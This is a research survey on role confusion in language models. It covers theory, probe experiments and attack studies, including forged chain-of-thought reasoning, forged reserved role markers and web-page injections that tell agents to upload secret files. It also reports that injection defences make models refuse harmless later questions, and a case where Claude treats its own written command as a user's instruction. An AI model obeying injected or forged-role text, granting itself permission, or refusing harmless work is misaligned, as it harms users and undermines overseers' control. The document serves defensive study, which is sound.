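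These theorems show what a two-layer transformer can compute, but not which rule a large model learns. Edelman and colleagues chose the weights by hand and state that they have not proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, would find them. The theorems do rule out the explanation that role confusion occurs because the correct rule is too hard for a transformer to carry out.

### Evidence and binding labels

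The weight w matters because a network can combine rules, using both the wording and the role word. The proof gives a condition under which the role word always outweighs the wording.

When w is 1, the first theorem guarantees a score of more than 1/2 in favour of the role the network has read. For a smaller w, that contribution shrinks to more than w/2. The content contribution can't exceed (1 − w)M in the opposite direction, because an average of word scores can't be larger than the largest one. The role word therefore decides the result whenever

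w/2 > (1 − w)M.

Multiplying both sides by 2 gives w > 2M − 2Mw. Moving the terms with w to one side gives w(1 + 2M) > 2M, and so

w > 2M / (1 + 2M).

With M = 3, as in the invented vocabulary, w must be greater than 6/7, or about 0.86. At w = 0.9, the role word contributes more than 0.45 and the most misleading wording contributes at most 0.30. At w = 0.5, the role word might contribute only slightly more than 0.25, while the wording could contribute as much as 1.5 in the opposite direction. The role word may still outweigh the wording at that setting, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

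Below the threshold, the declared role is evidence that enough contrary wording may outweigh. Above the threshold, the role is binding because no wording can reverse the decision. The browser rule against raising a file's privilege is binding in the same sense, since a file labelled as an image can't become a web page however many HTML tags it contains.

The threshold rises with M. If some token were a million times more common in user text than in tool text, M would be about 13.8 and w would have to exceed 0.965. If a token appeared in user text but never in tool text, M would be infinite and only w = 1 would be enough. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that every token has some chance of appearing in both. A developer who doesn't know how large M is therefore can't pick a weight just below 1 and be sure that the label will bind.

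A high w also isn't enough by itself, because w doesn't measure which markers the network accepts. With w = 1 and η = 1, wording has no influence, and the role word, even one the attacker wrote, determines the role the network assigns.

### Why ordinary conversations don't settle the matter

All three rules give nearly the same answers on clean conversations, so a model can do well in training with any of them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a general problem. It calls a training process underspecified when the process can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights can determine which one training produces.

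They distinguish this from cases where the training data reward the wrong cue. For example, some photographs of skin lesions include ink marks that doctors drew around suspected cancers, and a model that ignored the ink would do worse in training. With roles, a model can rely on the real markers without doing worse in training, because they are always correct, but the training data don't require it to.

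The two marker rules are even harder to separate. Edelman and colleagues show that if no conversation contains an imitation marker, the network's internal values and scores are identical for every setting of η, because η has nothing to act on. Judging by content is easier to distinguish because it sometimes fails on clean text, when a user's message happens to read like tool output.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) helps show why that difference matters. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The description consists of a rule and corrections for the rule's errors, and the corrections get longer as the number of examples grows. The learner therefore prefers a simple but unreliable rule until there are enough examples for a more complex rule to save more in corrections than it adds in length.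 Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading markers takes 1,000 bits more to describe than judging by content and saves 0.01 bits per message. The learner would switch to reading markers after 100,000 messages. But if the two rules never differ on the data, the saving is zero, and no number of clean conversations will make the learner switch. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of coloured digits, where colour served as the shortcut, so it offers only a possible explanation for what happens in language models.

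Some evidence from small transformers suggests that the simpler rule tends to come first. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained them to predict sequences in which each token depends on the one before. The networks first learned to predict from how often single tokens occurred, then switched abruptly to the correct statistics for pairs of tokens. The simpler solution may have delayed the correct one.

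### The toy experiment

To see which rule training selects, the role-spoofing paper trained two-layer transformers on artificial conversations. User messages came from one distribution of tokens and tool messages from another. The model's replies came from two more, one for replies to users and one for replies to tools. To predict a reply, the model therefore had to work out who had spoken. Messages averaged 32 tokens, and each document held up to 256.

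Training had three stages, meant to imitate the way developers build a chat model:

1. Pretraining lasted 500 steps. In 90% of the documents, nothing separated the messages or named their roles. The other 10% used imitation markers, much as raw web text may include transcripts and code but no reserved tokens.
2. Instruction tuning lasted 200 steps and used clean conversations with real markers. From this stage on, the network learned only from the content of the model's replies.
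3. Adversarial training lasted 400 steps. In half of the documents, some user or tool messages had content drawn from the other role's distribution. The correct reply still followed the true role. No document contained imitation markers.

The researchers scored an answer by checking which of the two reply distributions was closer to the network's prediction. They repeated the training 64 times with different random seeds.

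| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Nearly always correct | Accurate |
| Content-only spoofing | Fooled | Accurate |
| Structure-only spoofing | Nearly always correct | Fooled |
| Combined spoofing | Fooled | Still fooled, slightly less often |

The middle column matches the rule that judges by content, and the last column matches the rule that accepts any marker. The network's attention changed in the same way. After instruction tuning, the network attended almost entirely to nearby content. After adversarial training, it attended to the most recent role word that seemed to open a message, whether or not the marker was real. Three-layer networks gave similar results.

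Adversarial training taught the network to rely less on wording, as intended. But the training examples didn't penalise it for accepting imitation markers, and pretraining had given it a reason to accept them. The researchers chose that second condition when they designed the experiment. Their choice is plausible because web text contains labelled dialogue, but the experiment can't establish how strongly real pretraining encourages the same habit. When the researchers fine-tuned the much larger Qwen3.5-27B against content-only spoofing, the protection carried over only slightly to imitation markers.

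Training against one kind of spoofing can make another kind more effective. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves when this can happen in a simplified linear model, where each cue adds to or subtracts from a total and the answer is right if the total is positive. For example, with invented strengths of 2 for the real markers, 1.5 for wording and 3 for imitation markers, structure-only spoofing gives a total of 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. The answer is correct because the wording still points to the true speaker and helps offset the imitation markers. If training removes the influence of wording, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the answer is wrong.

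Under combined spoofing, the total in this example rises from −2.5 to −1, which is better but still wrong. The toy network's results show the same pattern. Alavi proves that in this model removing a shortcut never makes the worst case worse, even when it harms particular cases. The comparison is only an analogy, because Alavi's experiments used images and the toy network came to rely more on markers as well as discounting the wording.

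### Shortcuts in larger models

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models trained against prompt injection learn roles or only what attacks look like. The usual tests can't distinguish these possibilities, because attacks appear only in the low-authority role during both training and testing. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, then gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests. They added an instruction to drop those limits either to the user's message, where the model should ignore it, or to the system message, where it carries the developer's authority. The original model refused 100% of the time when the instruction was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. The tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so the training had removed most of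 the model's sensitivity to role.

For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, on about 2,300 harmless examples and no attacks. The system message contained a task, and the user's message could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. One task was to say whether a question called for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer. The user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct response was "Hypothetical". In this design, the system role gives instructions and the user role supplies only data, as a tool does for an agent.

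They then tested the model on attacks of kinds it had never seen in training. The system message described a password check, and the user's message tried to extract the instructions or gain access. The table gives the share of correct responses on four sets of attacks collected from online games:

| Stage of training | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
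|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| After the first training set | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| After adding swapped examples | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

The model still failed on some easy attacks, even though the first training set seemed to have taught it a good deal about roles. In one attack, the user asked for a grammar check. Grammar checking resembled tasks that had appeared as system instructions in training, and the model followed the request in the user's message too. To test whether the model was relying on the type of task, Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The answers stayed largely the same, though they should have changed if the model used the roles. It had learned to identify an instruction by the type of task, which is a version of judging by content.

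Adding swapped examples to the training data made this shortcut unreliable and produced the results in the last row. But the model had another shortcut. It became much less resistant to attack when the researchers placed a few general sentences, such as a reminder to be accurate, before the main instruction in the system message. In a simplified version of the attack, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when placed after the main instruction.

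The meaning of the added sentences might have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues changed only the distance from the start of the input. In one test they inserted blank filler, and in another they kept the text the same but changed the position numbers that mark each token's place. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the system message as an instruction as the distance grew. It appeared to give privileged status to whatever came first and to treat everything after that the same way, regardless of role.

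Ye and colleagues later found a similar effect inside gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system message at the hundredth token. Their role probe rated the unmarked text at the start as almost 100% system text, and the real system message as about 5%. In 160 other prompts, where the system and user messages conflicted, the probe's readings helped predict when the model would follow the user's instruction. The readings scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while predictions from the prompt's length scored 0.59.

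Position affects different models differently. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave pairs of conflicting instructions to 14 open models in 26 configurations, counting runs with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. They varied how the instructions were delivered but not their wording. When both instructions were in one message, models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and the later one had the advantage in 16 of the 26 configurations. These figures measure which instruction a model followed, not which role it inferred, but they make it unlikely that closeness to the start is a universal sign of authority.

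Some defences against injection have taught models a different position rule, which is to reject text that comes late in the prompt, whether or not it is harmful. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) by giving models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 trained with a defence called StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without the defence, it refused the second question 4% of the time. The model had learned this rule because attacks in such training data often come late in the prompt.

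Wang and colleagues suspect that models rely on other cues over role markers because the markers are a weak signal in the chat format. Pretraining gives a model strong mechanisms for identifying the first tokens of an input, but it includes little text with role markers. They expect that adding training examples to remove one shortcut will usually expose another, and they propose strengthening the signal that separates the roles.

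## Experiments showing that wording can override the declared role

Wang and colleagues concluded from their model's answers that it wasn't using role markers. But if a model gives the same answer after researchers swap the system and user messages, it may have missed the swap, or it may have identified both roles correctly and given them no weight. In their role-confusion paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Ye and colleagues tried to distinguish these two possibilities by reading the inferred role from a model's activations before it replied.

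### Recognising a role and remembering an attack

Ye and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, distinguish two ways a model can resist an injected command. It can recognise the role, identifying a web page as tool output and ignoring every command in it, however phrased. Or it can remember the attack, matching a request to upload a password file with similar requests from its training and refusing, whoever made the request.

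The injection fails whether or not the model relies on memory. The difference appears only with new attacks and with honest requests that resemble attacks. A model that relies on memory may obey a new attack and may refuse an honest request because it looks like an attack.

Human testers who kept revising their attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against leading models of late 2025, although the same models had near-perfect scores on fixed sets of attacks. In their June 2026 essay, Ye and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of memorization. In a May 2026 test that the essay cites, automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4.

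This record is consistent with memorization but could also occur without it, because a persistent attacker needs only one success. If a model misidentified the role in 5% of attempts, independently each time, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Researchers need to measure the role the model infers to find out which explanation is right.

### How a role probe works

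Because wording and markers nearly always agree in real conversations, a probe trained on them might learn to recognise questions and reveal nothing about roles. Ye and colleagues avoided this by putting the same text in every role:

1. They took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma3, two collections of text that developers use for pretraining. They chose passages that weren't conversations or instructions.
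2. They placed each passage in each of the five roles, using the target model's real markers. This produced about 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens per model.
3. They ran the sequences through the model and saved the activations for every token in the passages. They left out the markers themselves, so the probe had to learn how a marker changes the model's processing of the text that follows it.
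4. For each layer of interest, they trained a classifier to identify the role from a single token's activations.

For example, an advertisement for a beginners' barbecue class appears once as system text, once as user text and so on. Its wording can't help the classifier, because it is the same every time.

The probe could still have identified final answers by their distance from the reasoning marker, because many chat templates put the answer after the reasoning section in the assistant's message. To control for this, the researchers inserted random filler of varying length into the reasoning section before each answer. They put matching filler at the start of the other sequences to keep the positions comparable.

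The classifier is a multinomial logistic regression. For each role r, it multiplies the activations h by learned weights and adds a constant, which gives a number z(r). It then converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(z(r)) / sum of exp(z(s)) over all roles s.

In an invented example, a token with a z of 3 for reasoning, 1 for assistant and 0 for each of the other three roles would have a probability of being reasoning of 20.1 / 25.8, or 78%. The paper calls this reasoning score "CoTness", after chain of thought, another name for a model's written reasoning. The user score, or "Userness", is the corresponding probability for the user role. Researchers average the scores over a passage.

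A reasoning score of 85% means that the activations resemble those that real reasoning markers produce in neutral text, not that the model is 85% certain of the source or will act on the text. The probe's probabilities for the roles also have to add up to 100%, even when a passage resembles none of those roles.

The researchers used a probe only if it accurately classified new neutral passages and identified the roles in real conversations with correct markers. The probe's training data contained no conversations.

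### One conversation with three sets of markers

The first experiment used a short conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, including the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues changed the markers but not the words, then measured the average reasoning score of the text that the model had originally written as reasoning.

| Markers | Reasoning score of the reasoning text |
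|---|---|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| No markers | 83% |
| Whole conversation inside one user message | 85% |

With correct markers, the user's messages had an average reasoning score of 3% and the assistant's answers 5%, so the probe separated the roles well. The score hardly changed without the markers, even though removing them should have removed the only thing the probe had learned to detect. In the third version, the reasoning text had a user score of only 2%, even though all of it was marked as part of a user message. The assistant's answers, which were in the same message, scored 92% as assistant text and 1% as user text.

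Ye and colleagues infer that the model has no separate internal features for text with reasoning markers and text that sounds like reasoning. Both move the activations in the same direction, and wording moves them further. The markers must have some effect, because the probe learned to tell the roles apart in neutral text. Their influence seems large when the wording favours no role and small when it strongly favours one. The model behaves like Edelman and colleagues' small network would if the weight on the role word were well below the level at which the label becomes binding.

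The experiment covers one conversation and doesn't isolate style. Even without markers, the passages keep their original order of question, planning and answer. The model could use that order, or the meaning of the sentences, to work out who is speaking. Style, order and meaning are all part of the content, so an attacker can imitate any of them.

### The same conflict in four models

To test whether the result held more widely, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations from two public collections, OpenAssistant and ToxicChat. They kept the human messages and had each target model write new replies, so the assistant's text would be in that model's own style. Then they placed each whole conversation inside a tool message, which gave the user's words the same label as a web page fetched by an agent.

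If the markers determined the inferred role, the user score would fall to about 0% and the tool score would rise to about 100%. The table shows the averages for text that people had written as users:

| Model | User score in a user message | User score in a tool message | Tool score in a tool message |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
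| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 76% | 19.5% |

Changing the declared role lowered the user score by 3 to 12 percentage points. The new label affected assistant-style text no more than this, and its assistant scores were still 85% to 98% inside a tool message. The pattern held from the early layers through the later ones. When the researchers removed the role markers, the scores were often between those for the correct and the wrong label, which also suggests that the markers have a weak effect.

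A real injection is usually a few sentences inside a long web page, and the surrounding text may help the model identify the injection as tool output. Ye and colleagues traced one successful attack on an agent token by token and found that the injected command had a user score of 51%. That is high for text from a web page, but well below the 76% to 88% in the table.

Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. In their essay, Ye and colleagues mention a known pattern in which Claude, in its own message, writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real instruction from the user. An agent that does this could give itself the permission it was supposed to get from a person.

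### Forged reasoning and the rewording test

A probe score describes only the model's internal state, so the researchers developed an attack called CoT Forgery to test whether misidentified text also affects the model's behavior. In this attack, text added to a user's message or a web page imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed.

Ye and colleagues tested the forged-reasoning attack on six OpenAI models with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. Neither the requests alone nor standard jailbreaks succeeded more than 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time against three GPT-5 models. It also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time against three models from other developers.

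The results were similar in the secrets-file test from the opening section. The researchers hid the upload command in 100 web pages that agents had to summarize, and had another model judge whether each agent tried to carry it out. An ordinary injected command succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and no more than 2% of the time against the other models. Adding forged reasoning to the command raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

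The forged text worked almost as well when the researchers replaced its justifications with plainly irrelevant ones. The average success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for the plausible versions. If the text had worked by persuading the models, the plausible versions should have done much better. The small difference fits the idea that the models treated the text as a conclusion they had already reached, and did not evaluate it as an argument from someone else.

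For the rewording test, another language model was told to rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the content but removing the phrasing and sentence structure typical of the target model's reasoning. The success rate fell for every model, and the average fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged text's average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%, while its user score rose from 3% to 63%. The original forgeries had scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%.

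The reasoning score of a forgery started low and rose as the model processed more of it. A model that identifies the speaker by content would show this pattern, because each additional word in the right style adds evidence. The scores of reworded forgeries never rose as high as those of genuine reasoning.

Ye and colleagues also changed one feature of the style at a time:

| What the rewriting changed | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
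|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| The most characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| The five most characteristic two-word phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All stylistic features | 20% | 10% |

Sentence structure mattered most, but replacing a single phrase reduced the success rate by 19 points. Such a small change in wording is unlikely to affect how convincing an argument is. The paper presents these as results for gpt-oss-20b, but that model's success rate in the main test was above 80%, and the figures of 61% and 10% match the averages for all six models. The order of the rows is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

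### Whether rewording changes only the inferred role

The rewriting model may have altered the argument slightly despite its instructions. But in the test with irrelevant justifications, much larger changes to the argument had almost no effect when the style stayed the same, so slight alterations are a weak explanation for the drop.

Training offers a more serious alternative explanation. OpenAI trained o4-mini and the gpt-oss models to reason explicitly about safety policies before answering. In that training, a helpful answer usually comes right after a passage, written in a certain style, that concludes the request is permitted. The models may have learned to answer helpfully after such a passage without first identifying who wrote it. Rewording the passage would then disrupt that learned pattern, and the reasoning score would fall at the same time only because it also responds to style.

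Memorization could also contribute. Without the style, the forgery reads like a user arguing that the rules allow a harmful request. Models might refuse it because they recognise this familiar kind of jailbreak. The original forgery was new to them, so they had no such pattern to match. If the results for both versions depended on what the models remembered, the success rate would overstate the effect of the inferred role.

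A stricter test would rewrite the forgeries just as heavily but keep the style of reasoning. If success stayed high, researchers could rule out the rewriting itself as the cause. Changing only the inferred role would still be hard, because wording is one of the main things the model infers it from.

### Probe scores and attack success

If role confusion causes injections to succeed, attacks with higher scores should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this twice on gpt-oss-20b, each time measuring the score from the input before the model produced any output.

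The researchers first used 626 jailbreak attempts, made up of an original and a reworded forgery for each of the 313 harmful requests. The two versions differed in style but were meant to make the same argument. When the researchers grouped the attempts by reasoning score, the success rate rose almost steadily from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

Because this curve pools the two versions, it doesn't show whether the score adds information beyond which version was used. The original forgeries had much higher scores and success rates than the reworded ones. Suppose every original succeeded 85% of the time and every reworded version 10%, regardless of score. The combined curve would still rise steeply, because the low-scoring groups would be mostly reworded attacks and the high-scoring groups mostly originals. To show that the score adds information, success would have to rise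 with score among attacks of the same version.

The second test used ordinary injections against an agent, with no forged reasoning. The researchers couldn't vary style in the same way because users have no uniform style to remove. In their essay, they call this explanation a half-truth, since certain stock phrases do raise the user score. Rewriting the command might also have made it more or less similar to attacks from the model's training, which would have made it hard to tell role recognition from memorization.

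The researchers kept the command fixed and changed what the text around it claimed about its source. They wrote 212 templates, some of which stated in plain words that the command came from a user, a tool or the assistant, while others imitated the markup of other models' chat formats. The templates also differed in punctuation and layout. For each of 1,000 attempts, the researchers drew a template at random and placed it in one of ten Wikipedia articles, which the agent had to summarize. They measured the user score of the command alone, so the average excluded the words of the claim.

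Attacks in the group with the lowest user scores succeeded 2% of the time, while those in the group with the highest scores succeeded 70% of the time. Templates that claimed to quote the user made up 24% of all templates but all of the top 5% by user score. An attacker's statement about who was speaking therefore changed how the model represented the next sentence, even though that sentence and its declared role stayed the same.

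This test supports a different claim from the first. It suggests that the inferred role predicts success, but it doesn't show that style determines the inferred role, because the test didn't vary style. Some templates also included false structure cues, so the results don't separate the effect of a plain statement from that of imitation markup. Later experiments by Edelman and colleagues give structure more weight than the role-confusion paper does.

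Claiming to be the user might also increase success directly, without any change in the inferred role. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with both the user score and the claimed role. With the user score U running from 0 to 1, the result was

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01U + c,

where c is 0.84 if the template claims to be from the user, −0.64 if it claims to be from a tool and 0 if it claims to be from the assistant. The formula gives these predictions for two example scores:

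| Claimed role | Predicted success at a user score of 10% | Predicted success at a user score of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| User | 33% | 75% |
| Tool | 10% | 40% |

The score therefore predicts success even among templates that claim the same role. An increase of 10 percentage points in the score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 2.4, based on a standard error of 1.30 on the coefficient). The researchers adjusted the standard error for repeated use of the same templates, because 1,000 draws from 212 templates use each one nearly five times on average.

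The regression is better evidence than either curve because the comparison no longer depends mainly on which role the attacker claimed. But it can't account for everything that differs between templates. A layout that separates the command from the article could make the command more conspicuous, and might raise both the user score and the chance that the model follows the command. The user score would then predict success without causing it.

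### Limits of the probes

A linear probe can find a difference only if it appears as a direction in the model's activations, so it may miss a role that the model represents in a more complicated way. Ye and colleagues found strong linear separation between user and assistant text in every model they tested, but they found it less often for reasoning text. Both success curves and the tomato conversation come from gpt-oss-20b, the model with especially clear separation for all roles.

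There is also some doubt about what the probes detect. A reasoning marker leads the model to expect text that reads like reasoning, and so does a passage already written in that style. A high reasoning score could therefore partly reflect the kind of text the model expects next, not only whether it treats the passage as its own conclusion. The link with attack success suggests that the score is related to how much authority the model gives the passage, but doesn't establish that the two are the same.

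Ye and colleagues defend the probes on the grounds that real markers, imitated style and stated claims all shift the same scores, and that these scores predict behaviour absent from the probes' training data. But probes can predict well for the wrong reason. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites work in which probes for injected text relied on dataset source, text length or position. Using identical passages in every role protects role probes from these errors during training, but not from every confound in the attacks researchers later apply them to.

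Predicting behaviour is also different from controlling it. The LessWrong forum post *steering role confusion* reports no statistically significant change in attack success from steering tests. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) likewise distinguishes reading a role from finding an edit that changes behaviour.

The four models in the probe experiments had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models might follow the markers more closely, a question Ye and colleagues leave to future work. They couldn't probe o4-mini or the GPT-5 models because outside researchers can't access those models' activations. The evidence for these models consists of attack success rates and the effect of rewording, so researchers can only infer from behaviour that the models misidentify roles.

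### Position and the system role

Position affected the system score much as style affected the scores for the other roles. Besides the misplaced system message described in the previous section, Ye and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b with the system message in its normal place at the start. The message's system score still fell rapidly from one token to the next, so its later part looked less like system text.

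Every role occupied the same positions in the probe's training data, so the link between position and role must have been learned by the model. One likely reason is that gpt-oss-20b always receives a standard system message at the beginning of its input, so in ordinary use position identifies that message almost as reliably as the marker does.

This may explain the swapping experiments. If the model treats early text as system text regardless of its marker, swapping the system and user labels changes little inside the model, and the answer stays the same. The model would then be failing to identify the roles, a step that comes before ranking them. Ye and colleagues measured this only in gpt-oss-20b, and they note that developers train models on system messages in very different ways.

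The position effect doesn't help an ordinary injection much, because an agent usually reads a web page late in the conversation, where the page's position won't make it look like a system message.

### Why newer models resist forged reasoning

By June 2026, the leading closed models could mostly resist the forged-reasoning attack, according to the essay by Ye and colleagues. The high success rates in their paper came from late-2025 models. Ye and colleagues suggest that newer models have learned to discount their own reasoning when it doesn't sound right, but still don't identify roles correctly. On this account, the models still rely on wording, but are less easily misled by one style.

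With that defence, a model that can't tell forged reasoning from its own has to treat both with the same suspicion. Ye and colleagues argue that this wastes effort and makes the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do, because the model no longer always acts on its conclusions. Developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would lose some of the information they rely on. An attacker could also look for a style that the model doesn't yet treat as suspicious.

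The essay presents this explanation tentatively and reports no probe scores for the newer closed models. The attack would also have succeeded less often if the models had become better at recognizing roles, or if a separate filter had removed suspicious text before the model saw it. The companies that run these models could check by measuring whether forged reasoning still gets a high reasoning score when the attack fails. If it does, the model is still misidentifying the speaker and is refusing for another reason.

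## How much authority the role marker itself carries

Changing the role markers around a conversation barely changed the inferred role in the probe experiments by Ye and colleagues, because the wording still pointed to the original speakers. Other researchers kept the wording fixed, changed only the markers or the declared role, and found that a marker can have a large effect on what models do. A model that relies on markers is harder to mislead with style alone, but an attacker who can forge a marker gains more. The model's security then depends on whether the serving software lets outside text become a real marker.

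### A false claim under a different role

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, measured the effect of the declared role outside prompt injection. They put a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They repeated the test with an identical copy of the statement in a user message, a tool result or a system message that presented it as a memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the new roles significantly increased how often the model said the statement was wrong. Across those ten combinations, the largest increase ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

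A second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points, which suggests that the extra copy did not help simply by drawing attention to the error. On Qwen2.5-72B, setting the statement off with brackets or tags that named no role raised the rate from 17% to at most 40%, while the system message raised it to 70%. The role may not account for all of the difference between 40% and 70%, because the system message also introduced the word "memory", and a nonsense word in its place worked less well.

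The effect also ran in the opposite direction. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when it came from the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from any other role. Each setting had only 30 tasks, and models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. The role mainly changed whether a model treated the claim as something it could reject.

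### Identical text, different tokens

A forged role marker can reach the model as one reserved token or as several ordinary tokens that decode to the same text. This let Zhan and colleagues separate the effect of the reserved token from the effect of the text.

They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent has a task from its user and reads a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. In direct-harm cases the instruction is to use a harmful tool, and in data-stealing cases it is to send away the user's data. An attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's tool in its next output. The researchers prepared each case in four versions:

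- Reserved: the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
- Split: the same characters reach the model as ordinary tokens.
- Length-matched: the forged markers remain reserved tokens, but ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are cut into smaller pieces until the token count equals that of the split version.
- Plain: the injection has no markers and names the roles in ordinary words.

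The length-matched version is necessary because splitting the markers adds 7 to 33 tokens, and the extra tokens alone could change the model's behaviour. It also makes the test conservative, because cutting words into unusual pieces might confuse the model slightly, which would lower that version's success rate and make the reserved token look less important than it is.

The researchers define the identity gap as

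identity gap = success rate of the length-matched version − success rate of the split version.

For direct-harm attacks on GLM-4.5, the gap is 60.0 percentage points (71.1% − 11.1%), a net difference of 240 successful attacks over 400 cases. The plain version had a success rate of 0.0%. The visible text of the markers raised the rate to 11.1%, the reserved tokens raised it to 71.1%, and avoiding the extra tokens raised it to the reserved version's 71.5%.

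The table gives success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding.

| Model | Attack | Identity gap | Plain | Split | Length-matched | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 58.2 | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 50.2 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 60.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 |
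| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 65.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 58.6 | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 8.1 | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 0.5 | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 |

On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, the gap was between 39 and 66 points. The researchers ran each test three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. All but the last row met that standard.

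Splitting a marker also disturbs the text at the marker, which the length-matched version doesn't reproduce. The researchers therefore placed the extra tokens directly before or after the marker. This lowered the gap by more than 3 points only on Llama-3.1, where the gap stayed above 40.

The gaps were smaller in AgentDojo, where an agent has to complete a whole task and an attack counts as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal. Across 409 pairs of user task and injected task, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. In a set of banking tasks, Llama-3.1 had a gap of 12.4 points. Attacks of every kind succeed less often in AgentDojo, which leaves less room for a difference. With reserved tokens, the attack on Llama-3.1 succeeded in only 22.5% of banking cases.

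### When the visible text is enough

Qwen3-8B responded mostly to the visible text. In direct-harm attacks, the split version, which spells out the markers in ordinary tokens, had a success rate 55 points higher than the plain version, and restoring the reserved tokens added only 8. Capitalising one letter of the split markers lowered success by 39 points, but changed it by less than 10 on the other models. Qwen3-8B therefore recognised its own markers by their characters, even without the reserved tokens, so its behaviour is close to the rule of accepting any marker.

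On Llama-3.1, by contrast, attacks with split markers succeeded 40% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than attacks in plain words. The characters of a marker therefore didn't help the attacker without the reserved token, and the injected request itself accounts for much of the success of split attacks. Llama-3.1 is thus closer to following the rule of accepting only real markers.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned the reasoning off, the success rate of the split version on direct-harm cases fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rates for the versions with reserved tokens rose slightly. The identity gap grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. On Qwen3-32B, it grew from about 18 to 35 points.

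Much of the fall came from replies in which the model called no tool. The researchers conclude that the model acts directly on the injected instruction when the reserved token is present, but otherwise has to work out from the text that a new turn has begun, often by reasoning about it. Reasoning helped the weaker forgery succeed here, although it is often expected to make models more careful.

### What instruction tuning changes

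Reserved markers appear at the real boundaries between messages during the training that turns a base model into a chat model. If a model learns to treat them as authoritative from this training, the chat version should respond to them more strongly than the base version does.

The researchers couldn't compare attack success directly, because base models don't finish their turn and often run on to the length limit. Instead, they supplied the start of a tool call and compared the attacker's tool with the user's tool by their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The identity gap in logits is the lead of the attacker's tool over the user's in the length-matched version minus the same lead in the split version.

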